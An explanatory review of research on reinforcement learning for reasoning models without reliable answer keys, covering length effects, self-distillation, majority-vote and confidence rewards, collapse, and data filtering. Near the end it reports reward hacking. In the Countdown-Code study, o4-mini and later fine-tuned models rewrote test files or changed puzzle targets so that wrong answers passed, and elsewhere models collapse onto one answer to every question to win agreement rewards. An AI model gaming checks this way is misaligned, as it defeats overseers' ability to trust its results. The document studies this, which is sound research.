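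Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the adaptive version had discarded useful long answers to these questions, and that sampling 24 answers recovered the loss by finding more that were both short and correct. This explanation is doubtful because keeping 8 of 24 answers discards a larger share of the long ones than keeping 8 of 16, which should do more harm if the model needs long answers. Each group also has only seven or eight questions, so the dip and the recovery could both be due to chance.

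Their most effective rule ranked answers by reward divided by length. This favours short answers among the right ones, but long answers among wrong ones with negative rewards, because dividing by a larger number brings the ratio closer to zero. Some long wrong answers therefore stay in the group, where their negative weights directly discourage the model from producing them. The rule removed 71 to 85 per cent of the excess length, with an accuracy of 69.5 per cent on the 2025 AIME. Many of the removed tokens seem to have been padding. On one geometry problem, the GRPO model calculated the area of the same triangle six times, while the model trained with this rule did so once.

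### When shorter answers lose their doubts

An answer can also get shorter because training removes something the model needs. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this in self-distillation, which trains a model to match the predictions it makes when it can see the solution. The method has no rule about length, but it made answers to maths problems considerably shorter. On the 2024 AIME, the score fell by about 41 per cent for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, by 46 per cent for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion, and by 12 per cent for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. GRPO on the same training problems slightly improved the DeepSeek model.

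Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of expressed uncertainty. Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" or "maybe" before checking a step or trying something else. A teacher that can see the solution rarely needs to do this, and the student learns to copy its confidence. In one AIME problem, the models had to count the ways to fill a grid with six digits so that the rows and the columns each add up to a given number. The model trained with GRPO checked both conditions several times and correctly answered 45. The self-distilled model worked out what the rows required, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000 without checking the columns.

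Short answers tend to be confident, so the researchers needed to separate the effects of length and confidence. They began by giving the DeepSeek model different amounts of help on 100 problems and counting how often it used ten words that express doubt.

| What the model saw | Share right | Average tokens | Words of doubt | Words of doubt per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
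| The final write-up of a solution, without the working | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model had written after seeing the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, with its working | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows that the number of words of doubt fell proportionally more than length. With the full solution, the answers were a seventh as long and contained a twentieth as many words of doubt.

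Next, they fine-tuned the model on two sets of 800 answers, all of them correct, so a filter for correctness would have removed none. Training on answers written without help barely changed the model's scores. Training on answers written with the full solution in view lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 54.8 to 20.2 per cent and on MATH-500 from 92.2 to 65.5 per cent. But the answers written without help averaged about 12,000 tokens and the others about 2,000, so this experiment cannot show whether the scores fell because the answers expressed less doubt or because they were shorter.

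The most direct test changed GRPO to penalise the ten words of doubt, even in right answers, but not length. Accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation, perhaps because a model can express doubt in many other ways. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt does harm. But the answers also became shorter, so the test doesn't show that the same cut in length would have been harmless if the words of doubt had stayed.

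Two other measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. Kim and colleagues found that the ten words changed in frequency 30 to 40 times as much as an average word. But they compared absolute counts, and if every answer became shorter, common words like "wait" would lose more occurrences than rare ones. They also asked the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible. Its words of doubt rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer, and the student still got much worse. Perhaps 31 was too few, or a model that already has the answer cannot demonstrate real checking by adding hedges. A stronger test would compare training answers of equal length, some with the doubts removed and others with the same number of tokens cut elsewhere.

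Self-distillation can also reinforce its own effect. In most of these experiments, the teacher was a fixed copy of the original model. When the teacher instead slowly followed the student, answers shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher, and the student then learned from that more confident teacher.

### How answers grow longer

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a model write several answers to each request and score them itself, then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. Over three rounds, the average answer grew from about 1,100 characters to 2,550. The model's win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo rose from 10 to 20 per cent, though Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may have contributed. Language models often favour longer answers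 when they act as judges, so a model that grades itself can reward length in every round without any designer intending it.

A follow-up from the same year, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, changed how the training pairs were chosen. When several answers scored close to the best, the program picked the shortest as the preferred answer, so length was used only to break near-ties in quality. This correction adds little computation. The model kept improving on a version of the benchmark that adjusts for length, so its gains didn't come simply from writing more.

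After that, much of the work on reasoning moved to rewards based on checking the final answer, which leave no judge to impress. Answers grew anyway, often to many thousands of tokens. One explanation lies in how GRPO averages its loss. Leaving out some terms that keep the updates small, GRPO maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, where Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

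Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρᵢₜ is the new probability of its token t divided by the old one. Aᵢ is the answer's advantage, the weight GRPO gives it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that the factor 1/|oᵢ| creates a bias. This factor spreads a fixed amount of credit or blame over all the tokens of an answer, so each token in a long wrong answer gets very little blame. Their correction, Dr. GRPO, drops this factor and the division by the standard deviation.

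The table gives the weight on each token for a group of four answers, two right (advantage +1) and two wrong (advantage −1), leaving out the common factor 1/G. The corrected version uses the same divisor for every answer, here 1,000.

| Answer | Standard GRPO | Without the length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +0.005 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.005 | −0.001 |
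| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Standard GRPO favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones. On hard problems, where most answers are wrong, the second effect should dominate. The correction removes both effects, and it also gives a right answer of 1,000 tokens five times the total influence of one with 200.

Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that this makes already wordy models wordier. They used a similar correction, which gives equal weight to every token in the group. The model's answers still grew from 4,000 to 14,000 tokens in 100 training steps, so correcting the formula is not enough to stop the growth.

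Fatemi and colleagues dispute this explanation because a longer answer has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor, so its total doesn't shrink. They point instead to the token that ends an answer. Training lowers the probability of the tokens in a wrong answer, including the one that ended it, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. After a right answer, it becomes more likely to stop there. This effect would remain after Liu and colleagues' correction, which fits the growth in the Phi-4 experiment. But the two explanations are compatible, because the first concerns the penalty on each token and the second concerns only the token that ends the answer. Fatemi and colleagues themselves use the division by length to explain why GRPO favours the shorter of two right answers.

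They find a similar tendency in PPO, an older algorithm that uses a value network. If the reward comes only at the end, the average loss for an answer of T tokens is roughly proportional to

−R / (T × (1 − λ))

where R is the final reward minus the value network's last estimate, and λ controls how far the reward spreads back to earlier tokens. With λ = 0.95 and R = −1, this comes to 0.2 for 100 tokens and 0.02 for 1,000. A long failure thus costs less than a short one. The formula isn't conclusive, since a lower loss on long answers doesn't guarantee that the update will make answers longer. To test the idea, the researchers trained a small model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Its answers grew longer as its loss fell. There were no successes to reinforce, so longer answers here cannot be a sign of better reasoning.

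GRPO had the opposite effect on four unsolved olympiad problems, where answers quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, and only the penalty for moving away from the original model remains. The answers probably shrank because shorter ones incur less of this penalty. Neither model had solved anything, but a developer who saw only the length curves might conclude that one was learning to think harder and the other to be concise.

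### How much accuracy do shorter answers cost?

Fatemi and colleagues used their analysis to shorten answers without rewarding brevity. They further trained two fully trained reasoning models with PPO on eight MATH problems. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −0.5, and an answer that wasn't in the required box −1. Their analysis predicts that if a model can sometimes solve a problem, its answers will get shorter as it succeeds more often.

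| Test | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Tokens, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 7B model | Tokens, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 (maths competition) | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM (science questions) | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |

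Average length fell by 54 per cent for the smaller model and 40 per cent for the larger one. All six maths scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.2 points, although the researchers describe accuracy as preserved. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0 to 58.4 for the smaller model and from 71.6 to 72.1 for the larger one, but only because of the multiple-choice science questions. Better formatting may account for part of that gain, since training penalised answers without a box. The researchers also picked the versions of the models that gave the shortest answers while staying reasonably accurate, so other versions might lose less accuracy. For many uses, halving the length of answers would be worth a loss of two points.

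*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a method with two stages. In the first, the model writes eight answers to each problem, and the developers fine-tune it on the shortest right one. (An alternative first stage removes the summary that models tend to write before the final answer.) The second stage uses GRPO with a penalty on whatever the model writes after it first reaches the right answer:

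reward = 1 − (tokens after the first correct answer / all tokens), for a right answer

If a solution of 1,000 tokens first reaches the right answer at token 600, its reward is 0.6. If the model starts with a wrong answer and corrects itself at token 900, the reward is 0.9. The penalty therefore does not apply to doubt that leads to a correction. It is always less than 1, so a long right answer still gets a higher reward than a wrong one. But the program finds the first correct answer by matching text, so if the answer is 2, a 2 that happens to appear early in the working might trigger the penalty.

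Across seven benchmarks, the version that removes summaries shortened the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 28 per cent and lowered its accuracy from 69.9 to 68.7. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote 40 per cent less, and its accuracy fell from 74.8 to 72.2. The abstract gives these losses as 1.6 and 2.5 points. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 26 per cent less, and its accuracy rose from 50.3 to 50.7.

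Fine-tuning on the shortest correct answer had little effect by itself. Length fell by 9 per cent, and accuracy fell from 69.9 to 69.7. The penalty caused most of the reduction in length and most of the drop in accuracy.

### When does length separate good answers from bad?

Length is most useful when the task determines how long a right answer must be. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained small models on tasks such as adding numbers. Each model then repeatedly answered slightly harder problems and trained on its own answers. In some tasks, mistakes built up from round to round. Wrong answers were often too short because the model had dropped digits, so the researchers discarded answers that were much shorter than others in the same batch. The sum of two 20-digit numbers has 20 or 21 digits, so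 an 18-digit answer must be wrong. The filter works without an answer key, but it can't catch a wrong answer with the right number of digits, so the researchers also compared the answers of several models.

An essay or a proof has no such fixed length, and the right length for a maths solution depends on the problem. For comparison, *Correct, Concise and Complete* tests a fixed limit, which gives no credit to answers over 8,000 tokens and is later lowered to 4,000. Each method gets a combined score for accuracy and brevity. The limit raised this score from 81.7 to 89.1 on MATH-500, which is fairly easy for the model, but lowered it from 75.8 to 69.8 on the 2025 AIME and from 69.4 to 61.0 on graduate-level science questions. Since the score gives credit for short answers, the model must have lost a good deal of accuracy on the harder questions. The penalty on tokens after the first right answer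 did better on all three, because it lets the model take as long as it needs to solve a hard problem.

A developer can avoid the worst failures by comparing only answers to the same question and by giving correctness priority over length. That doesn't prevent the problem Kim and colleagues found, where short, correct training answers made the model worse. The effect depends on whether the missing tokens contributed to the reasoning. A word count can't distinguish between cutting a sixth calculation of the same area, which is safe, and cutting the step that identifies a mistake, which isn't.

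The damage also depends on how varied the problems are. Self-distillation had worked well in earlier experiments on chemistry, where the questions came in only six main types, and on programming, where training and testing used the same 131 problems. Kim and colleagues reproduced the contrast by varying the number of maths problems used for training. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shorter answers began to hold back the training score. On new problems from other sources, the models trained on the fewest problems declined the most. A developer who tested such a model only on problems like those in its training set would see only shorter answers and better scores.

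## What happens when the learner's own agreement or confidence decides?

Without an answer key, a developer can reward a model for agreeing with itself. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), an early method of this kind from 2025, uses a *majority-vote reward*. The model samples several answers to a question, and a program finds the most common one. Each sample that gives this answer gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

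Suppose the model answers the coat problem 16 times, and ten samples give 96 dollars while six give the right answer, 100. If the majority vote decides the reward, GRPO gives each 96 a weight of +0.77 and each 100 a weight of −1.29. With an answer key, each 96 would get −0.77 and each 100 would get +1.29, so the vote reverses the sign of every weight. If the majority answer had been right, the vote and the key would have given identical weights.

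### Why agreement and confidence sharpen what the model already prefers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how far one round of this training can move a model. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check of the final answer.) Let p be the share of samples that give the majority answer, so that its odds are p/(1 − p). If training runs until it reaches the best policy for that round's reward,

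new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the policy that started the round. Correctness doesn't appear in the formula.

Other methods reward confidence directly, using the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. He and colleagues list several versions. For an answer of T tokens, four of them are:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average over the T positions of KL(uniform distribution ‖ policy) |
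| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of the policy at the T positions |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the T tokens written |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of the T tokens |

All four are higher when the model puts more of its probability on a few tokens. For a single-token answer, rewarding log-probability with β = 1 squares the odds in each round. The next table applies both rules to an answer that the model initially gives 60 per cent of the time, assuming only one other answer is possible.

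| Rounds | Share under majority vote | Share under log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 69% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% |
| 3 | 97% | 96% |
| 4 | 99% | 99.8% |

Rewarding agreement raises the share of the learner's most common answer, here from 60 per cent, which researchers call *sharpening*. Accuracy on this question rises with that share if the answer is right, but falls from 40 per cent to about 1 per cent if it is wrong.

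The argument for training on agreement is that sharpening improves overall accuracy if the model's most common answer is usually right. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to each question 60 per cent of the time and a single alternative the rest of the time, and the alternative is right whenever the most common answer is wrong. If the most common answer is right on seven questions in ten, sharpening can raise accuracy from 54 per cent to 70. If it is right on only four in ten, accuracy can fall from 48 per cent to 40. The argument is stronger when wrong answers differ from one another. If the right answer to a question has a share of 40 per cent and six wrong answers have 10 per cent each, the right answer is still the most common, so training on agreement can lead the model to give it every time.

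### Does the proof of collapse hold?

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state a proposition they call model collapse. If training rewards the most common sampled answer, the probability of the model's most probable answer, y*, converges to 1, and if y* is wrong, reward hacking follows. In their proof, y* always earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, so each training step raises the log-probability of y*. Since a log-probability cannot exceed 0, they conclude that it converges to 0, which corresponds to a probability of 1.

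The proof's last step has a gap. A share that keeps rising must converge, but its limit may be below 100 per cent. For example, it could rise from 60 to 65 to 67.5 per cent and so on, and never pass 70. The proof's other assumptions make the gap easy to close. With two possible answers, the share p of the favourite grows at the rate 2p²(1 − p)², which is positive until p reaches 1, so the share cannot settle at a lower value.

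The proof also assumes that the most common answer in a sample is the model's most probable answer. If the model gives one answer a probability of 60 per cent and a single alternative the rest, the more probable answer wins a majority vote over 16 samples about 79 per cent of the time, counting half of the ties. If the split is 52 to 48, it wins only 56 per cent of the time. Training therefore still converges on one answer, but when two answers start out almost equally probable, it can converge on the less probable one.

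The proof's third simplification is to leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. At β = 1, this penalty would stop training after the first round in the table, with the share at 80 per cent. In practice the penalty is much too weak to matter. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.0001 in their experiments, and even at β = 0.1 the share would reach 99.997 per cent.

The proposition's most important assumption is that the model learns each answer to each question separately, as if it kept a table with one adjustable number per entry. Under that assumption, the worst outcome is that the model becomes certain of its initial majority answers. Accuracy would then level off at the share of questions on which those answers were right, which is often higher than the initial accuracy. The proposition therefore doesn't explain a collapse in which the model gives nearly the same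 output whatever the input.

Majority-vote reward can spread a single answer across questions only if the questions share parameters, as they do in any real network. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 0 to every maths problem. Its samples always agree, so it gets the full reward on every problem. If a network drifts towards answering 0 on some questions, it becomes more likely to answer 0 on others, and each new majority for 0 strengthens the drift.

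### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had not been tuned to follow instructions, on about 17,000 maths problems. They tested it on three competition sets, sampling 32 solutions per problem. At first, training with majority-vote rewards matched or beat training with an answer key. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. The *reward accuracy*, or how often the vote gave the same reward as a key would have, also fell.

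They then compared five rewards, tuning each separately. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. The product of token probabilities led to very short answers, and both entropy rewards led to repetition. Arithmetic explains both the short answers and the repetition. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for 10 tokens and 0.00003 for 100, so the model gets a higher reward by stopping early. The average log-probability is −0.105 at either length, but it improves to −0.020 if the model writes 10 such tokens and then repeats itself for 90 more, each with a probability of 0.99.

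He and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for diverging from the original model, and the number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the problems. They conclude that the limit may be fundamental. This is plausible, but most of the tuning used one small model and one set of problems.

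Researchers tested whether training corrects mistakes by training a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 of them, the model became more certain of its initial answer. It went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The researchers then picked six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, trained the model on each alone, and tested it on two other problems. It went from wrong to right on both. These same two problems had improved when the model trained on them directly, so its confidence already favoured the right answers. The result shows that sharpening the model's existing preferences on one problem can carry over to another, but two test problems are too few to show how often this helps.

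### Why small sets of problems are safer

The number of training problems had a large effect. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Performance stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but the model began hacking the reward with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems three times, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

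In the run with 32 problems, the model trained on each one 600 times and became certain of its answers. He and colleagues suggest that it memorised isolated answers without changing how it solves problems in general. As evidence, they report that the divergence from the original model was 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Both figures are small, so the size of the change is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Perhaps a network can easily learn 32 separate answers, but with thousands of problems it can reach agreement more easily by giving them all the same answer. The experiments don't test this directly.

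These results are the main argument for short *test-time training*, in which a developer trains a model on the problems it has to solve, without their answers. When He and colleagues did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then held steady. It also rose on AIME 2024, which the model had not trained on. A developer who only needs answers to 40 problems could take a majority vote of the untrained model's answers instead. But a trained model can give the majority answer in a single attempt, and the improvement on AIME suggests a benefit beyond the vote.

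It is less clear where that benefit comes from. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong, although it had a share of more than 40 per cent. After 100 steps, the majority never matched the right answer, yet scores on both competitions still improved. The model cannot have learned correct solutions from these rewards. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes early gains to learning the right output format, which a wrong majority can teach as well as a right one. (Some models even improve under random rewards, so a gain on its own doesn't show that the votes were informative.)

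### Which models can learn from their own votes?

He and colleagues also found large differences between models. Under majority voting, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B by step 40. A version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout.

They measure this with the *Model Collapse Step*, the first step at which reward accuracy drops below 1 per cent when a model is trained with the majority-vote reward. Among seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with an answer key. The measure predicted these gains better than the usual method, which compares a model's accuracy on a single attempt with its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. With settings that speed up the collapse, measuring all seven models took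 662 steps and 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion tokens for training every model with an answer key.

The seven collapse steps were 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between three weak models and four strong ones. He et al. also write that the measurement needs no answer key, but they define reward accuracy by comparison with the true reward, which requires one. A developer without a key would have to detect the collapse another way, such as by noticing that the model gives the same answer to unrelated questions.

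In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on the model. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems in maths or science, with rewards based on an answer key, majority voting or self-certainty. Under majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, made lasting gains. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

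Their selection of problems made this a hard test for agreement. They sampled 16 answers to each problem, kept only problems with between 1 and 15 right answers, and drew equally from all levels of difficulty. This filter makes sense when the reward comes from an answer key, because GRPO learns nothing from problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. For majority voting, the filter removes the problems where the vote is most reliable and keeps many where right answers are in the minority. It also requires an answer key. A developer without one could filter by the size of the majority, but He and colleagues' 32 problems show that a large majority can still be wrong.

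Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that wrong rewards are only part of the problem. They replaced some of the correct answers in the answer key with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at maths and science when up to 70 per cent of the key was wrong, while Llama models got worse once about 50 per cent was wrong. These wrong answers stayed fixed during training and differed between questions, so answering 0 every time would have earned almost nothing. With majority voting, the rewarded answer changes as the model changes, which is why a model can earn reward by giving the same answer to every question.

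Rahman and colleagues then tried to prepare a model that had failed, Llama-3.2-3B, by fine-tuning it on 43,500 maths problems with either full written reasoning or final solutions only. Fine-tuning on reasoning allowed the model to improve under majority voting, and it improved most when they had first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on final solutions didn't help under majority voting, even after that extra training. The standard instruction-tuned Llama didn't improve either.

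The researchers attribute the difference to *faithfulness*, or whether the written reasoning supports the final answer, and a judge model rated the better-prepared models as more faithful. But the set with full reasoning contained about a billion tokens and the other about 270 million, so the amount of training may have contributed. The researchers had also kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so the model had trained on a good deal of checked material before it could learn from its own votes.

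### How much exploration prevents a model from settling on one answer?

A developer can also try to stop sharpening with an *exploration bonus*, a term in the reward or the loss that encourages varied answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong this term must be. They model training on a single question and call a policy collapsed when one answer dominates, so their calculation doesn't cover collapse across questions, where the model gives the same answer, such as 0, to every question.

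In the simplest version, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a term with coefficient c pulls the policy towards giving all n possible answers equally often. If one answer has share M and the others are equally likely, the two forces balance when

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

For ten possible answers, this gives three regimes. Below c = 0.10, one answer always takes over. Above c = 0.28, the policy always ends up uniform. Between these values, the outcome depends on where the policy starts, as the table shows.

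| Share of the leading answer at the start | Coefficient above which it doesn't take over |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0.27 |
| 50% or more | 0.28 |

A bonus of 0.20 will therefore stop an answer with 20 per cent of the probability from taking over, but it won't undo a takeover that has already happened. Once one answer has most of the probability, nearly every other sample agrees with it, so the reward for agreement is larger and outweighing it takes a larger bonus than at the start of training.

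The coefficient also has to be set precisely. An answer that starts with a share of 60 per cent rises to 95 per cent with c = 0.05 and to 76 per cent with c = 0.20. A coefficient of about 0.27 holds it at 60 per cent, but would also pull a 90 per cent answer down to 60. Above 0.28 the share falls to 10 per cent, the same as for every other answer, so whatever the model had learned about the question is lost.

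Hwang and Hwang also prove that a term that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking. Such a term can keep a correct answer among the samples, where a separate checker might find it, but it cannot turn a wrong majority into a correct one. Raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast the policy settles.

The right coefficient depends on details that developers might not expect to matter. With ten answers and groups of 16 samples, the two boundaries are 0.088 and 0.243 when the reward is the share of other samples that agree, and 0.363 and 0.766 under TTRL's majority vote. A coefficient of 0.30 would therefore undo a takeover with the first reward but be too weak to prevent one with the second.

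The same is true of a bonus for rare answers. If developers add it to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its coefficient must exceed 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G samples, or 0.37 for groups of 16. The formula follows if the bonus is minus the logarithm of an answer's share of the group. When 15 samples agree and one differs, the one that differs gets log 15 more bonus than the others, and this difference times the coefficient must exceed the majority's reward of 1. A bonus added after the division needs a coefficient two to three times as large, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the majority's reward.

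Hwang and Hwang tested their calculations on a small network and two language models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct picked one letter for each multiple-choice question, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote full solutions to MATH-500 problems. They report that the thresholds moved as predicted in all three settings. On MATH-500, a bonus added before the division prevented the takeover and raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right, but single answers were less accurate than with plain TTRL. The bonus is therefore useful mainly to developers who have another way to identify the right answer.

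### Can a different signal correct a wrong majority?

Zhang and colleagues propose looking at the reasoning as well as the final answer. Their method, CoVo, samples several solutions and divides each into steps. After each step, it measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer the samples reached. *Consistency* is the share of steps at which a solution's own final answer is the most probable. *Volatility* measures how late in the solution another answer was still the most probable.

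Right and wrong solutions differ sharply in consistency and volatility. On MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, consistency averaged 0.82 for right solutions and 0.24 for wrong ones. On MATH-500, volatility averaged 0.27 for right solutions and 0.82 for wrong ones. CoVo combines the two measures across all solutions with the same final answer, so a minority answer can receive a higher reward than the majority answer if its solutions are more consistent and less volatile. In the coat problem, three solutions that headed for 100 from early on could receive a higher reward than five that reached 96 only at the end.

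However, the way CoVo combines consistency and volatility has a flaw. It penalises differences in volatility among solutions with the same final answer, so a group with uniformly high volatility loses nothing. CoVo represents each solution as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. It adds up the arrows for each final answer, and the reward is the length of the sum divided by the number of solutions. If all the solutions have the same volatility, their arrows point the same way, and the reward is their average consistency, whatever the volatility is.

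After one pass through the training problems, the gains in accuracy over majority voting were tiny.

| Model, tested on MATH-500 | Key (GRPO) | Majority vote (TTRL) | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.8 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 67.4 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.4 |

A difference of 0.2 points is one question out of 500. The table supports majority voting at least as well as it supports CoVo, since both did about as well as training with an answer key for as long as training lasted. The better evidence for CoVo is that its reward accuracy stayed high during training, while that of majority voting became unstable. But He and colleagues' most stable runs took about four passes through the data to collapse, so a single pass cannot show that CoVo avoids collapse. CoVo still relies on the model's own probabilities, and it gives the highest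 consistency score to a model that is sure of a wrong answer from the first step.

He and colleagues think it is more promising to have the model check its own answers on tasks where checking is much easier than solving. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking one takes a line of arithmetic. Qwen3 models reached higher accuracy when they judged their own solutions than with an entropy reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the checks, then recovered and stayed above 0.5 while the true reward kept rising. The instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent with either of two checking prompts, but the base version learned with only one.

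## Can correctly filtered data still teach the wrong behaviour?

Filtering can decide whether a model gets better or worse when it trains on its own attempts. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) tested this on GLM-4.6, an open-source language model, using chains of related changes to real software projects. The model wrote its own version of each change, then acted as a judge and compared it with the programmers' original. It could revise its work up to three times using the judge's comments, and the researchers kept a trajectory if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

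They then fine-tuned one copy of GLM-4.6 on filtered trajectories and another on unfiltered ones, with 1,181 queries in each set.

| Test | Before training | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
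| τ²-bench, retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

The filter prevented a disaster, but the resulting model was barely better than the original. The average score rose by only 0.016, and all of that gain came from SciCode, where the model solved 11 of 65 problems, up from 4. The other four scores fell slightly on average.

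The damage from training without the filter is harder to explain than it looks, since copying all of its own attempts should leave a policy roughly unchanged. The paper attributes the damage to noise in the data. Perhaps the practice tasks were so much harder than the tests that the model failed most of them, and training then spread the habits from those failed attempts to bugs it used to fix.

A variant of the dataset contained 2,786 trajectories for single changes instead of chains of changes. It presumably went through the same filter, yet training on it lowered the SWE-bench score from 0.608 to 0.166. The paper attributes the drop to the missing links between one change and the next.

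Filtered data can teach the wrong behaviour in at least three ways. The filter may let bad examples through. It may check only the answers, while the model also learns from the reasoning that led to them. Or training a model on its own outputs may change it in ways that depend little on which outputs the developers kept.

### Bad examples that pass the test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a setting where they could count the bad examples exactly. It uses Countdown, the number puzzle from the self-checking experiment with Qwen3 models. The model receives two files and can edit both. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and the other contains a test that checks the solution.

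Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26. A correct solution is 3 × 7 + 5. A model that can't find it could change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the test so that it accepts anything. All three attempts pass the test, which is the proxy. The true reward compares the solution with the original numbers and target, and the researchers never used it for training. They counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the test but failed this comparison.

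The researchers generated about 16,000 solutions with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test as training examples. About 1.2 per cent of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. They occurred naturally, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The researchers fine-tuned several smaller models on this set and then trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles, mainly rewarding them for passing the test.

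After fine-tuning, the models hardly ever cheated, so a check at that stage would have found almost nothing. During reinforcement learning, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B climbed to between 80 and 90 per cent, and both exceeded 96 per cent in the final evaluation. Neither model learned to cheat from reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning, and only two of the eight models trained that way did.

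GRPO's weights help explain how a rare habit can grow quickly. If 16 attempts at a hard puzzle include one hack and 15 honest failures, the hack gets a weight of +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. But GRPO can only reinforce a hack that the model produces, and a few examples may be enough to make the model produce one. The kind of cheating also matched the examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target.

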